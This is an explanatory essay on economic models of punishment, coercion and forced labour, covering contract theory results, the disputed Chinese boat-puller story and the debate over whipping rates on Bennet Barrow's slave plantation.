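Clark Nardinelli's 1982 article, *Corporal punishment and children's wages in nineteenth century Britain*, treats beatings as an unpleasant feature of a job, like danger or dirt. Nardinelli argued that a firm in a competitive industry that beat children would have to offer more to attract them, as "compensations for the disamenity of being beaten". Perelman, in *More Stephen Cheung, from my Manufacturing Discontent*, quotes the passage and asks whether any parent seriously believes that children would make such a calculation.

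The running example shows why wages alone could not settle the question. Suppose the outside option is 0. A mill that beats children then pays 1.125 more on average than one that pays nothing and tolerates shirking, but 1 of that compensates for the extra effort and only 0.125 for the beatings. It pays 1.125 less than a mill that gets the same effort through bonuses alone. Higher wages at mills with corporal punishment would therefore be consistent with Nardinelli's argument, but most of the difference could be pay for harder work. Lower wages would not disprove it, because the mill without beatings might be paying a rent.

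The argument also depends on the children having a real choice. A child whose outside option is below −1.25 gets no compensation, because the child would stay without it.

Competition among employers is a further difficulty because it tends to eliminate pain in the example. If employers compete until they make no profit, and wages are their only cost, they pay workers the whole value of a success. Whenever hard work is worth doing, that value is at least 2.5, enough to make the worker work hard. A competitive employer who beat workers would gain nothing and would have trouble hiring.

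The cost of machinery can change this. Suppose a success is worth 5 and the employer must spend 3 per worker on the mill. Shirkers produce 2.5 on average, which is less than the mill costs. Diligent workers produce 4.5, which leaves 1.5 for wages. Without pain, the employer would have to pay 2.25 to get hard work, so there would be no jobs.

If employers can use pain and compete for workers, they pay the full 1.5 on average, or about 1.67 after each success, and threaten pain worth 0.83 after each failure. After subtracting effort and the average pain, the worker gets about 0.42, so these workers would be better off with a job that included beatings than with their outside option of 0. A single employer could push them back down to 0 and keep the difference, minus a small amount lost to extra pain.

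Gregory Clark made a similar claim about factory discipline in 1994. In a passage that Perelman quotes, he wrote that "Workers effectively hired capitalists to make them work harder". In the mill example, this could be true if equipment is expensive, employers compete for workers, and workers understand the terms and keep their own wages. Young children are unlikely to have met the last condition.

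Perelman's other objection is that people can agree to terrible terms because they have nothing better. He notes that some people in China, Japan and Russia were so destitute that they sold themselves into slavery, and asks whether this indicates freedom or just an absence of choice. Workers in the model accept pain because their alternatives are bad, so the objection does not refute the model. But it is a reason not to treat their acceptance as evidence that the arrangement was good for them.

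In *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, Humphries (2000) criticizes Nardinelli's broader view that child labour was a sensible response to industrialization. She questions whether his economic model suits the early industrial economy, and whether individual choice realistically explains the decisions to send young children to work. She still wants historians to use economic theory, but critically and alongside the historical context.

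### The boat pullers

The most famous example of workers agreeing to be whipped is a story about Chinese boat pullers. Teams of men on the riverbank dragged boats upstream with ropes while an overseer, whom they had supposedly hired themselves, whipped anyone who slacked.

Landsburg (2014) explains in *Amazon's Bargemen* that each man might think his own effort makes no difference. If the others pull hard, the boat will arrive anyway, and if they don't, it won't arrive whatever he does. Everyone therefore relaxes and nobody gets paid.

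In a milder version, suppose six men share their earnings equally. Each man who pulls hard adds 3 to the total, but this takes effort that he counts as a loss of 1. His own share of the 3 is only 0.5, so he slacks. If all six pull hard, each earns an extra 3, for a net gain of 2. They could pay an overseer 3 in total, or 0.5 each, and every man would still be 1.5 better off. If the overseer caught every slacker, nobody would slack and he would never have to use the whip.

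These men would gain from the whip because, unlike the worker in the main example, they own the business and share the extra earnings. Whenever the principal uses pain and the outside option is between −1.25 and 1.25, the worker gets exactly the outside option. If a success is worth 10, the worker would prefer a principal who could not use pain, because the rent would then be 1.25 instead of 0. Even if the boat pullers did hire their overseer, that would be little evidence about whether an employee wants the boss to have a whip.

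There is no good evidence that Chinese laborers on the Yangtze paid someone to whip them. The statistician Andrew Gelman traced the story in a blog post, *Did Chinese laborers on the Yangtze pay someone to whip them?* (2022). Its source is the economist Steven Cheung, who wrote in 1983 that "the collaborators actually agreed to the hiring of a monitor to whip them". In 2018 Cheung said that he had seen the pullers as a child refugee in wartime Guangxi, on a journey from Liuzhou to Guiping. His mother told him that the boatmen had hired the man with the whip. He added that she might have made this up to entertain a boy of seven.

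Cheung told the story to the economist John McManus in 1970 and later tried to dissuade him from publishing it. McManus published it anyway in 1975, but he moved the scene to the Yangtze, far from the route Cheung described, and added a horrified American lady, who became a titled English woman in a later version. A 2015 article in the *Journal of Political Economy* printed the version with the English woman as a direct quotation from Cheung. Gelman accused its authors of making up the details, but the false quotation had already appeared in print in 1998. The journal later published a correction with Cheung's actual words.

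Gelman argues that if such a striking practice had existed, there should be witness reports of it. This is reasonable, but it can't rule out that some crew once hired such a man. The story usefully illustrates how shared earnings can lead to slacking, but it is not evidence that workers consent to violence.

Gelman also quotes Ronald Coase, an economist who complained in 2006 that his colleagues were casual about checking facts. Coase argued that economists who believe their theory tells them how people would behave see little need to study how people actually behaved. A model in which it makes sense to hire someone to whip you can make a doubtful story of people doing so easier to believe.

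Chwe's article discusses the dangers of rational-choice modelling, which explains what people do as the best way to get what they want in their circumstances. One such danger appears in the running example, where a worker whose alternative is worth −1.25 "accepts" a contract with no pay and pain worth 2.5 after every failure. The calculation is the same whether the alternative is that bad because of a famine or because the principal has threatened to kill anyone who leaves. Chwe's own definition of forced labour would distinguish between these cases, but his model takes the worker's alternative as given, which is Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main objection to it.

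## What punishment costs the punisher and how often it is carried out

Chwe's principal can inflict pain at no cost, but most punishers cannot. Someone has to do the whipping, guard the jail or supervise the child doing extra chores. Xu Lee cites an estimate that local communities in the United States spent $22.2 billion on jails in 2011. The principal can also lose labour by punishing a worker. Dickman's (2015) thesis on plantation whipping, *Honor, Control, and Powerlessness*, cites the historian Todd Savitt's finding that severe whippings kept some enslaved people from work for as long as a week. Whipping could also lower an enslaved person's resale value.

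Xu Lee's model adds the cost of punishing to the basic set-up. Making the worker one unit better off still costs the principal 1, and pushing the worker one unit below zero costs λ. If λ is 3, a beating that the worker counts as a loss of 2 costs the principal 6.

### When pain is cheaper than pay

The principal owes a reward every time the work succeeds but has to punish only when it fails. In the running example, a diligent worker succeeds nine times in ten, so promising one more unit of pay for success costs the principal 0.9 on average. Threatening one more unit of pain for failure costs 0.1λ on average, where λ is the cost of inflicting a unit of pain relative to a unit of pay. Both widen the gap between the worker's payoffs from success and failure by one unit, so the threat is cheaper whenever λ is below 9.

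In general, pain is cheaper when λ is below *p₁*/(1 − *p₁*), where *p₁* is the chance that a hard-working worker succeeds. If that chance were only 60%, the limit would be 1.5.

If λ is above 9, the principal uses pay alone. If λ is below 9, the principal uses the same amounts of pay and pain as in Chwe's model, which depend on the agent's outside option. The principal uses only pay if the outside option is above 1.25, only pain if it is −1.25 or less, and both if it is in between.

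The table assumes that the outside option is 0 and that pay alone would cost the principal 2.25 on average. The worker's loss is the rent that pain eliminates.

| Cost of a unit of pain (λ) | Principal's average cost | Principal's saving | Worker's loss | Net loss to the two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.625 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
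| 8 | 2.125 | 0.125 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 8, the principal makes the worker 1.25 worse off in order to save 0.125.

With a limit of 9 on λ, punishment can be worthwhile for the owner even when he loses a lot by it. Suppose each attempt is a week's work, a success is worth 10, and with every whipping the owner loses the whole of the next week's output, which is worth 9 on average. The worker counts the whipping as a loss of 1.25, so λ is 9/1.25, or 7.2. This is below the limit, so the owner still does better with the whip than with pay alone.

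Sympathy for the worker is another reason not to punish. In Xu Lee's version for parents, the principal counts a share of the agent's gains and losses as their own, which makes pain less attractive to use and rewards more attractive. If sympathy were the only reason not to punish, a principal in the running example would still use pain unless they counted the worker's payoff at more than 90% of their own.

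The all-or-nothing switch at λ = 9 comes from assuming that each unit of pay or pain costs the principal the same as the last. If costs instead rise with the square of the amount, a small amount of either costs almost nothing, so the principal always uses both. With λ = 1, a worker who cannot leave would face pain of 2.25 for failure and get 0.25 for success.

In Chwe's model, a principal may make people work even when the work is worth less than the effort, but costly punishment limits this abuse. When inflicting pain costs the principal nothing, the abuse can occur once the outside option falls below about −0.14. With λ = 1 the threshold is about −0.31, and with λ at 4 or more the abuse never occurs in the running example. It can persist even when pain costs the principal more than pay. Xu Lee gives a case with λ = 1.2 and an outside option of −1, where hard work costs the worker 1 and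 is worth only 0.9 to the principal. The principal still demands it because inducing it costs only 0.88.

### Why more effective workers can be worse off

Xu Lee shows that workers can be worse off when their effort becomes more effective, because they fail less often and threatening them becomes less burdensome for the punisher.

Suppose λ is 4, the outside option is −1.2, and a success is so valuable that the principal always wants the agent to work hard. An agent who shirks still succeeds half the time. Only the chance that hard work succeeds varies in the table.

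| Chance of success with hard work | Pay after success | Pain after failure | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 2.45 | −1.2 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 2.22 | −1.11 |

In the first row, diligent workers fail so often that the principal relies on pay. The principal switches to pain when the chance of success passes 0.8, and the worker's payoff falls from a large rent to the value of the outside option. Above that point, a more effective worker does slightly better, because the principal can make a milder threat and carries it out less often.

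Xu Lee applies this to a school that sets different rules for each pupil. The weakest pupils get praise and no scolding. The strongest can only be scolded, which they mostly avoid, and those in the middle are the least happy. Xu Lee remembers something like this from childhood, when teachers scolded top pupils harshly for less than perfect marks and praised the weakest for mediocre work.

The same reasoning offers an answer to Wittman's question of why capitalist societies reward productive labour while feudal societies punished unproductive labour. Xu Lee's partial answer is that the results of low-skilled work reveal effort more clearly. A tidy room shows that a child has tidied it, but a test score is weaker evidence of study. A principal rarely has to carry out a threat to punish failure when diligent people seldom fail.

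In *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2013) make a similar prediction for a different reason. They expect rewards to become more common as labour becomes more specialized, because when people do very different jobs, a rule backed by punishment puts the largest burden on those it requires to do the most. Both explanations fit Wittman's contrast, but so does the simpler one that serfs had worse alternatives than wage workers, and the contrast alone is not enough to choose among the three.

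### Threatened pain and inflicted pain

If the principal could see effort, the threat of punishment alone would be enough and λ would hardly matter. When effort is hidden, the principal has to punish some people. Everyone punished in these models has worked hard, because the incentives are strong enough that nobody shirks.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains that the best contract looks as if a statistician had designed it to detect shirking. It punishes results that are more likely if the worker shirked and rewards results that are more likely if the worker did not. He calls this surprising, because the principal already knows that the worker chose to work hard and has nothing to infer. The principal still has to punish failure, because a contract that excused failure would give the worker no reason to work hard.

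Better information reduces this suffering. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, which he and Shavell each published in 1979, extra information is valuable if and only if the principal can learn more from it about what the worker did. Suppose storms ruin one job in ten however hard anyone works, and diligent workers never fail for any other reason. A principal who can see the weather can excuse failures in storms and threaten pain worth 2.5 for failures on fine days. Shirking still adds 0.4 to the chance of pain, so the incentive is unchanged, but the principal never hurts a diligent worker. With an outside option of 0, a flat wage of 1 is then enough.

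A principal can use other workers' results to judge the conditions a worker faced. If everyone in a field picks little cotton on the same day, the cause is more likely to be rain than idleness.

### Very severe and very rare penalties

James Mirrlees found in 1975 that a principal can sometimes get arbitrarily close to the first-best outcome by making penalties extremely harsh and extremely rare. In his model, as Holmström retells it, output equals effort plus normally distributed luck. The principal pays a fixed wage if output is above a cutoff and imposes a fixed punishment if it is below.

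To see why this works, suppose that hard work is as bad for the worker as one unit of pain and raises average output by one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The table shows how much pain is needed to make hard work worthwhile as the cutoff moves further below a diligent worker's average.

| Cutoff, in standard deviations below the diligent average | Chance that a diligent worker falls below | Chance that a shirker falls below | Pain needed | Average pain of a diligent worker |
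|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 50% | 2.9 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 759 | 0.02 |

As the cutoff gets lower, the pain needed rises steeply, but the average pain falls because very bad results are much stronger evidence of shirking. A shirker is about three times as likely as a diligent worker to fall below the first cutoff and 43 times as likely to fall below the last. With λ = 1 and an outside option of 0, the principal's average cost drops from 1.93 to about 1.05, close to, but always above, the cost of 1 when effort is observable.

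Punishing less often does not by itself reduce a diligent worker's average pain. In the running example, a principal could whip one failure in ten at random, with ten times the pain, but the diligent worker's average pain would stay the same. There are only two results, and failure is never more than five times as likely for a shirker as for a diligent worker. Xu Lee finds that the principal also prefers to punish on the strongest evidence of shirking when there are more than two results. If better results are always stronger evidence of effort, the principal punishes only the worst result.

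Holmström calls Mirrlees's solution "extremely unrealistic". The proof requires that the worker's payoff can fall without limit, but there is a limit to how much anyone can suffer. The principal also needs to know the exact odds of very rare events. Suppose that, once in a thousand times, an accident wipes out a worker's output, whether the worker is diligent or idle. Most diligent workers who fall below the fourth cutoff are then accident victims, and a diligent worker's average pain at that cutoff rises from 0.02 to 0.78, which is more than at the strictest cutoff.

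Workers can also exploit a low target. The model assumes that they choose their effort once, before they know anything about their luck. But a cotton picker who can see the basket filling could stop as soon as it was safely over the cutoff. Holmström similarly describes salespeople on a monthly bonus who hold back sales for the next month once they have reached their target or have no hope of reaching it. This led him and Paul Milgrom to a 1987 model in which the best contract pays the same amount for each additional sale, so the incentive does not depend on how the month has gone so far.

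### Threats the principal would rather not carry out

All these calculations assume that the principal carries out the threat. But punishing the worker after the work has failed will not repair it, and the principal loses something by doing so. Xu Lee mentions Donald Trump's 2016 campaign threat to stop buying Saudi oil, which few people believed because the United States depended on imported crude.

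Xu Lee's second model drops the assumption. A principal and an agent interact over many periods and neither can leave, like a parent and child, so there is no participation constraint. The agent thinks only about the current period. The principal values the next period at a fraction δ of the current one and decides after each result whether to deliver the pay or pain announced. The agent sees that decision, and if the principal fails to deliver even once, the agent never believes another promise or threat and never works hard again.

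Xu Lee interprets a child's retaliation against a parent for failing to punish as a sign that the threat of punishment has lost its credibility, which parents fear will happen when they consider letting something go.

The principal therefore compares the cost of punishing now with the value of future effort. In the running example, hard work adds 4 to average output when a success is worth 10. If the principal threatens a punishment of 2.5 and λ is 1, carrying it out costs 2.5 today but preserves a gain of 3.75 in every later period (4 from hard work minus 0.25 for expected punishments). That is worthwhile if δ is at least 0.4. If λ is 5, the principal must be much more patient, with a δ of at least 0.82.

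Rewards have the same problem, since the principal would also rather not pay them once the work is done. A promise of 2.5 for success is credible only if δ is at least 0.59. This promise requires more patience than the threat at λ = 1 because the principal expects to pay nine times in ten, and so has less future profit to lose by breaking it.

A principal too impatient to rely on reward or punishment alone can sometimes combine them. At δ = 0.35, neither a reward of 2.5 nor a punishment of 2.5 is credible, but a reward of about 0.85 combined with a punishment of about 1.65 is, because the principal never has to deliver more than 1.65 at once. In Xu Lee's first model, the principal mixes pay and pain to keep the worker from leaving. Here the worker cannot leave, and the principal mixes them because large promises and threats are hard to believe.

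In Xu Lee's numerical example, shirkers never succeed, a success is worth 32, the effort cost is 1, λ = 0.25 and δ = 0.5. If hard work succeeds less than 11% of the time, no credible scheme can motivate it. Between 11% and 19%, the principal needs both pay and pain. At 15%, success has to leave the worker 6.67 better off than failure, and the principal can credibly offer about 3.6 of that in pay and has to threaten 3.1 in pain. Between 19% and 20%, pay alone is enough. Pain costs the principal only a quarter as much as pay here, but the principal would have to inflict it at least 80% of the time, because diligent workers fail that often.

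Above 20%, pain becomes the cheaper instrument. Xu Lee reports a second mixed range, from 20% to 23%, before the principal turns to pain alone, but this seems to be a mistake. Under the paper's own conditions, a threat of pain alone is credible from about 12%, so the principal should switch to it directly at 20%. A second mixed range can occur only if λ is above 1.

The need for credibility also rules out most of Mirrlees's penalties. At λ = 1, a principal who had threatened pain of 759 would have to spend 759 to protect a gain of about 4 per period. Punishing would be worthwhile only if δ were at least 0.995.

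### One threat and many workers

A principal who lacks the means to punish everyone may still be able to threaten everyone. When a worker complies, the principal has to hand over a promised reward but can reuse an unused punishment to threaten someone else. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2010) call this the multiplication effect in *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect*.

In an example from Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's 2005 draft, a dictator rules six billion people with one bullet. Each person values their life at 1,000, and the dictator demands an effort of 999 from each. He only has to check people in a known order. The first person will certainly die for disobeying, so they obey. The bullet is then available for the second, who also obeys, and so on. The population would be better off if one person disobeyed and was shot, but nobody wants to be that person. To get the same effort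 with rewards, the dictator would need six billion rewards.

The trick fails if people can act together, because the dictator can shoot only one of them if they all disobey at once. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest suggest that this is why a few police can control a large crowd until a riot starts, and why governments impose curfews, which make it harder to coordinate. The trick also fails if the principal divides a fixed punishment equally among the group whenever anyone disobeys. Ten workers who each have to make an effort of 1 would then obey only if the total punishment were worth at least 10, the same as the total reward they would need.

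In the draft's model, the principal can tell who has obeyed, so the principal never has to punish anyone. When results also depend on luck, a single threat motivates fewer workers. Suppose ten workers from the running example cannot leave, and the overseer has time to whip only the first person on a list who fails. The tenth worker is in danger only if the other nine succeed, which happens 39% of the time even when they all work hard. Keeping the tenth working would therefore require a threat of about 6.5 instead of 2.5. With 20 workers, the last would need a threat of 18.5.

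A principal can also reuse a threat against the same person. In another of the draft's examples, a criminal threatens to destroy a painting worth $100 unless the owner pays $90, and returns the next day with the same demand. The owner ends up paying $180 to save something worth $100. People who foresee this will avoid relationships that depend on threats if they can. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2009), in *Carrots versus sticks*, conclude that punishments are more dangerous than rewards when the principal does not care about the agents. Unlike a threat, a reward is something people can turn down if it is worth less than the effort.

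### The whippings on Barrow's plantation

Historians rarely know how often a master carried out his threats. Dickman writes that slaveholders in the American South were reluctant to record whippings. But Bennet Barrow, a cotton planter in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, recorded 160 whippings over 23 months in 1840 and 1841, usually with his reasons.

The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman used this diary in *Time on the Cross* (1974), a statistical study of slavery, to argue that earlier writers had exaggerated whipping and neglected rewards. They calculated that Barrow whipped each field hand 0.7 times a year on average. Herbert Gutman, Richard Sutch and other critics reexamined the diary and disagreed.

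The problem was the number of workers, not the count of whippings. According to San José State University's summary of the dispute, Fogel and Engerman took that number from an inventory made when Barrow died in 1854, which listed 200 slaves, of whom about 120 worked. The historian William Scarborough found only 129 slaves in the 1840 census. If the same proportion worked, there were about 77 field hands, and the rate rises to 1.03 whippings per hand per year. The critics' figure in Minding the Campus' *Slavery Revisited* (2024) is 1.1. One would expect this difference if the first calculation used two full years and the second used 23 months.

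Gutman preferred to express the same 160 whippings on Barrow's plantation as one every 4.56 days. The rate per worker is a better guide to how much the average person suffered from the whip, but Gutman's figure is more useful for judging how credible Barrow's threats were. According to Macmillan's *How Often Were Slaves Whipped?*, whippings on the plantation were public, and the other slaves had to watch. People who saw one every week had little reason to doubt that Barrow would carry out a threat.

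The strength of the threat depended on how much slacking raised the chance of a whipping, which neither figure measures. Nearly 80% of Barrow's stated reasons concerned poor work, which implies about 0.9 such whippings per field hand a year, or a risk of about 0.3% a day over 300 working days. The threat was powerful if a day of slacking would have raised that risk to 10%, but weak if it would have raised it only to 0.4%. The diary doesn't show how much slacking raised the risk, because Barrow could not record slacking he failed to notice.

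A low rate of whipping is poor evidence that the slaves Fogel and Engerman studied worked mainly for rewards, because a master who saw everything and whom everyone feared would hardly ever need the whip. According to San José State University's summary, whippings were infrequent for the average slave, but the possibility of one probably weighed heavily on people's lives.

Frequent punishment is also doubtful evidence that punishment fails. Macmillan argues that whipping did not work, because Barrow's complaints never stopped and "unabated whipping is itself evidence of the failure of punishment". But in a model with hidden effort, even a threat that makes everyone work leads to regular punishments, all of them for bad luck. To tell whether whipping worked, we would need to know how people would have worked under no threat at all, and Barrow never tried that. Macmillan's point still has some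 force, because Barrow complained again and again of shirking, often by the same few men, rather than of bad luck, so his threats were evidently not enough for everyone.

Some of Barrow's methods were also badly suited to getting people to work. The extracts in Watkins's *The Diary of Bennet H. Barrow, Louisiana Slaveowner* include a day when he whipped eight or ten pickers for bringing in too little cotton. This at least punished people who had picked less than others in the same fields. On another evening he struck his driver, the slave who supervised the rest, "not knowing who had done bad work". At other times he whipped every hand in the field. A picker who expects a whipping however hard they work has no reason to work harder, unless the pickers start to police one another.

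These mass whippings also cast doubt on the annual rate. Judging by the order of the extracts, three of them took place in 1839, just before the period that everyone counted: every field hand in January, a "general whipping" in April and every cotton picker in October. If the April whipping included every picker, each was whipped at least three times that year, nearly three times the critics' rate. The rate seems to have varied a good deal from year to year, perhaps with Barrow's temper or the quality of his cotton. According to Minding the Campus, nobody ever resolved whether he was typical of other planters.

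Barrow also punished people in ways that a count of whippings leaves out. He used chains, stocks and a plantation jail, held people's heads under water, and put one man on display on a scaffold at Christmas.

He also gave rewards, including $700 in cash at Christmas 1840, or a little over $5 for each person in the census. Gutman argued that these gifts were not a systematic reward for work. If everyone received them regardless of how they had worked, the gifts did not help satisfy the incentive constraint, though they may have made people slightly less inclined to run away.

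Barrow risked losing the people he punished, because they could run away. When he told a man named Dennis he would whip him, Dennis fled, and Barrow offered another slave $50 to catch him. He hunted other runaways with dogs, and he shot a man known as Ginney Jerry in the thigh as he was about to escape. The dogs and the gun made flight more dangerous, which allowed Barrow to treat the people who stayed more harshly, though they gave nobody a reason to pick more cotton.

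## Coercion that worsens the worker's alternatives

Acemoglu and Wolitzky model the kind of force that Barrow used against runaways. They conclude that such force also makes people work harder, because it lets an employer pay less for each success.

The word "coercion" covers two practices. One is hurting a worker after a poor result, which acts through the incentive constraint. The other is using force to make a worker accept a job or terms they would otherwise refuse. The force lowers the worker's outside option, so it acts through the participation constraint. From here on, "coercion" means only the second practice, and "pain" or "punishment" means the first.

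Acemoglu and Wolitzky call the tools of coercion "guns", a term that covers guards, confiscated identity documents, friendly courts, paramilitaries and strikebreakers. They note that employers have usually combined several. Their definition is close to the International Labour Organization's 1930 definition of compulsory labour as work that someone has not volunteered for and does "under the menace of any penalty".

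### How the model works

The model starts with an employer and a worker who have already met, so employers do not compete for workers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this assumption is often realistic. Slavers captured people, the law tied many serfs to the land, and many forced labourers today take a job because of false promises and then find they cannot leave.

The employer buys an amount of guns, *g*, and announces the pay and pain that will follow success and failure. The worker then accepts or refuses. A worker who refuses suffers *g* while escaping and then gets the outside option, *u*, so refusing is worth *u* − *g*. A worker who accepts chooses an effort level, *a*, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of success. The employer cannot see effort, the worker owns nothing, and inflicting pain does not reduce the employer's payoff.

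In equilibrium the worker accepts the contract, so the employer never uses the guns. He still has to buy them, because the worker would not believe the threat otherwise. By contrast, he has to inflict pain whenever the work fails.

As in Chwe's model, the employer pays *w* after a success and inflicts pain *z* after a failure. Effort now varies continuously, so the worker keeps adding effort until a little more is no longer worth it. If effort costs *c*(*a*), and *c*′(*a*) is the cost of a little extra effort, the incentive constraint is:

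*w* + *z* = *c*′(*a*)

The participation constraint is the same as Chwe's except for the guns:

*aw* − (1 − *a*)*z* − *c*(*a*) ≥ *u* − *g*

The employer makes this hold exactly, because otherwise he could buy fewer guns and still keep the worker. Solving the two equations gives the contract:

*w* = (1 − *a*)*c*′(*a*) + *c*(*a*) + *u* − *g*

*z* = *ac*′(*a*) − *c*(*a*) − *u* + *g*

For a given level of effort, one more unit of guns lowers the pay for success by one and raises the pain for failure by one. The difference between the worker's payoffs from success and failure stays the same, so the worker has just as much reason to work.

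Effort and coercion rise together because the employer pays only for successes. One more unit of guns saves him one unit of pay with probability *a*, so guns save him more when the worker works harder and succeeds more often. Guns also reduce the pay for each success, so the employer wants more successes. Economists call effort and coercion complements for this reason.

### A worked example

Suppose that effort costs *c*(*a*) = −ln(1 − *a*) − *a*. An effort of 0.5 then costs 0.19, an effort of 0.9 costs 1.40, and the cost grows without limit as effort approaches 1, the level at which success would be certain. Guns cost *ηg*²/2, where *η* is low if the law helps employers keep workers and high if it protects workers who leave. A success is worth 2 to the employer, and the outside option is 0.

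The cost of a little extra effort is *a*/(1 − *a*). First-best effort sets this equal to 2, which gives *a* = 2/3, or about 0.67. The contract becomes:

*w* = −ln(1 − *a*) − *g*

*z* = *a*/(1 − *a*) + ln(1 − *a*) + *g*

The employer buys guns until the last unit costs as much as it saves, so *ηg* = *a*. He also raises the worker's effort until the extra profit from more frequent successes, 2 − *w*, equals the cost of the higher pay he has to offer, *a*/(1 − *a*).

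Without guns, effort must satisfy 2 + ln(1 − *a*) = *a*/(1 − *a*). The solution is about *a* = 0.547, and the pay for success is 0.79.

If *η* is 1, the employer sets *g* equal to *a*, and the condition becomes 2 + ln(1 − *a*) + *a* = *a*/(1 − *a*). Both sides are about 1.65 at *a* = 0.622. Pay falls to 0.974 − 0.622, or 0.35.

If *η* is 0.5, an employer who followed the rule *ηg* = *a* would buy so many guns that pay would be negative. The worker has no money to hand over, so additional guns save nothing once pay reaches zero. The employer therefore buys just enough guns for the worker to accept without pay, *g* = −ln(1 − *a*), and chooses effort to maximize 2*a* − *g*²/4. Effort is then 0.70 and the quantity of guns is 1.20.

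The table compares these cases with an employer who can use neither guns nor pain.

| Employer's tools | Effort | Pay after success | Pain after failure | Guns | Employer's profit | Worker's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Pay and pain | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Pay, pain and guns, *η* = 1 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.30 | 0.62 | 0.83 | −0.62 | 0.21 |
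| Pay, pain and guns, *η* = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.20 | 1.04 | −1.20 | −0.16 |

In the last row, effort is above the first-best level. This happens whenever *η* is below about 0.61, the value at which pay reaches zero. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that, in general, effort exceeds the first-best level if guns are cheap enough.

Coercion can still look efficient to someone who measures only output and effort. The value of output minus the cost of effort is 0.85 without guns, 0.89 at *η* = 1 and 0.90 at *η* = 0.5. It falls below 0.85 only when *η* is less than about a third. Fogel and Engerman found that slaves in the American South were highly productive and argued that slavery may have been efficient. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model predicts the high productivity but does not support the conclusion. Fogel and Engerman also wondered why gang labour disappeared after the Civil War if it was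 so productive. The model offers one possible explanation, that the gangs depended on force planters could no longer use.

### Why guns always reduce total welfare

The worker ends up with *u* − *g*, so coercion always makes the worker worse off. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also prove that coercion lowers the worker's and employer's combined payoff.

Without guns, the worker gets exactly the outside option, so the employer maximizes the total by maximizing his own profit. If guns are added and effort stays the same, the worker loses *g* for certain, but the employer saves *g* only when the work succeeds and must also pay for the guns. The total therefore falls by (1 − *a*)*g* plus the cost of the guns. At *η* = 1, these two losses are 0.24 and 0.19. The total falls by another 0.02 because the employer now demands more effort than would maximize the total without guns.

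In Chwe's model, pain can raise the total because the principal cannot push the worker below the outside option. A worker with no rent to lose is no worse off, and the principal uses pain only when he gains from it, so the total rises. But a worker who has a rent loses it, which is why the total falls between the first two rows of the table. When Acemoglu and Wolitzky call coercion typically efficient in Chwe's model, they mean pain, not guns.

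Creating jobs can sometimes justify the use of pain, but not the use of guns. Suppose the employer has to spend 0.7 on equipment for each worker, so that the job exists only if he can use guns. At *η* = 1 he makes 0.13, while the worker is 0.62 worse off than if they had never met.

Guns may help employers enforce punishment. A worker who has just failed and expects a beating has a good reason to run away, and employers who cannot stop this cannot use pain as an incentive. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore extend the model to let workers flee after the result is known, assuming that guns can hurt a worker who flees then by no more than they would have hurt the same worker at the start. Coercion still reduces total welfare, and the other results hold in a slightly weaker form.

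If guns are far more effective against workers who have settled in, this late escape is never worthwhile and the original model applies. Between these two cases, the proofs do not rule out that a few guns could do some good by making punishment possible without making the worker's alternatives much worse.

### Productive employers and the trade in workers

In this model, workers do worse under a more productive employer, because he gains more from each success and so demands more effort and buys more guns. In ordinary labour markets, workers often do better with a more productive employer, because they get a share of the extra profit.

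When *η* is 1, raising the value of a success from 2 to 3 raises effort from 0.62 to 0.71 and guns by the same amount. The worker's payoff falls from −0.62 to −0.71, even though the pay for success rises from 0.35 to 0.53. In other versions of the model, pay can fall because the extra guns reduce it by more than the greater effort raises it.

Pay is therefore a poor guide to how coerced workers are doing. Fogel and Engerman and the International Labour Organization both found that coerced workers often earn almost as much as comparable free workers. In the example, the coerced worker of the more productive employer earns 0.38 on average and has a payoff of −0.71. An uncoerced worker whose success is worth 2 earns not much more, 0.43, but has a payoff of 0.

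A market in coerced workers moves them to the most productive employers, who will pay the most for them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that this makes the workers worse off, even if no one new is captured. They assume that the extra output does not lower prices. If it did, employers would have less reason to use coercion, which could offset some of the harm.

The trade can also reduce total welfare, even though it sends workers to places where they produce more. Suppose a success is worth 0.2 to the seller and 0.4 to the buyer, and *η* is 1. The sale raises effort from 0.16 to 0.26, but total welfare falls from −0.14 to −0.20 because the added coercion does more harm than the added output is worth. When success is worth more, the gain in output can outweigh this harm. A sale from an employer who values success at 2 to one who values it at 3 raises the total from 0.21 to 0.79, although the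 worker still loses.

The price of a captive is a fixed cost of coercion, like a fine for breaking a law against it. At *η* = 1, an employer who values success at 2 gains 0.17 from being able to use guns, and one who values it at 3 gains 0.24. An expected fine of 0.2 would therefore stop the first employer but not the second. A fine that does not depend on the number of guns would not change how harshly the second employer treats his workers.

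Coerced workers also have a reason to hide their abilities. In this example, a skill that raises the value of success from 2 to 3 lowers the worker's payoff by 0.09, so workers gain by not learning it, or even by sabotaging the employer's equipment. They do benefit from skills that are useful elsewhere, because those improve their outside option. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this difference is one reason coercion is rare in work that requires skills specific to one employer.

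### Better alternatives

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers use less coercion on workers with better outside options. This is the paper's most surprising result, since one might expect an employer to need more force to hold someone who has somewhere good to go. A worker with good alternatives is expensive to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort. He then has fewer successes to pay for, so coercion saves him less money.

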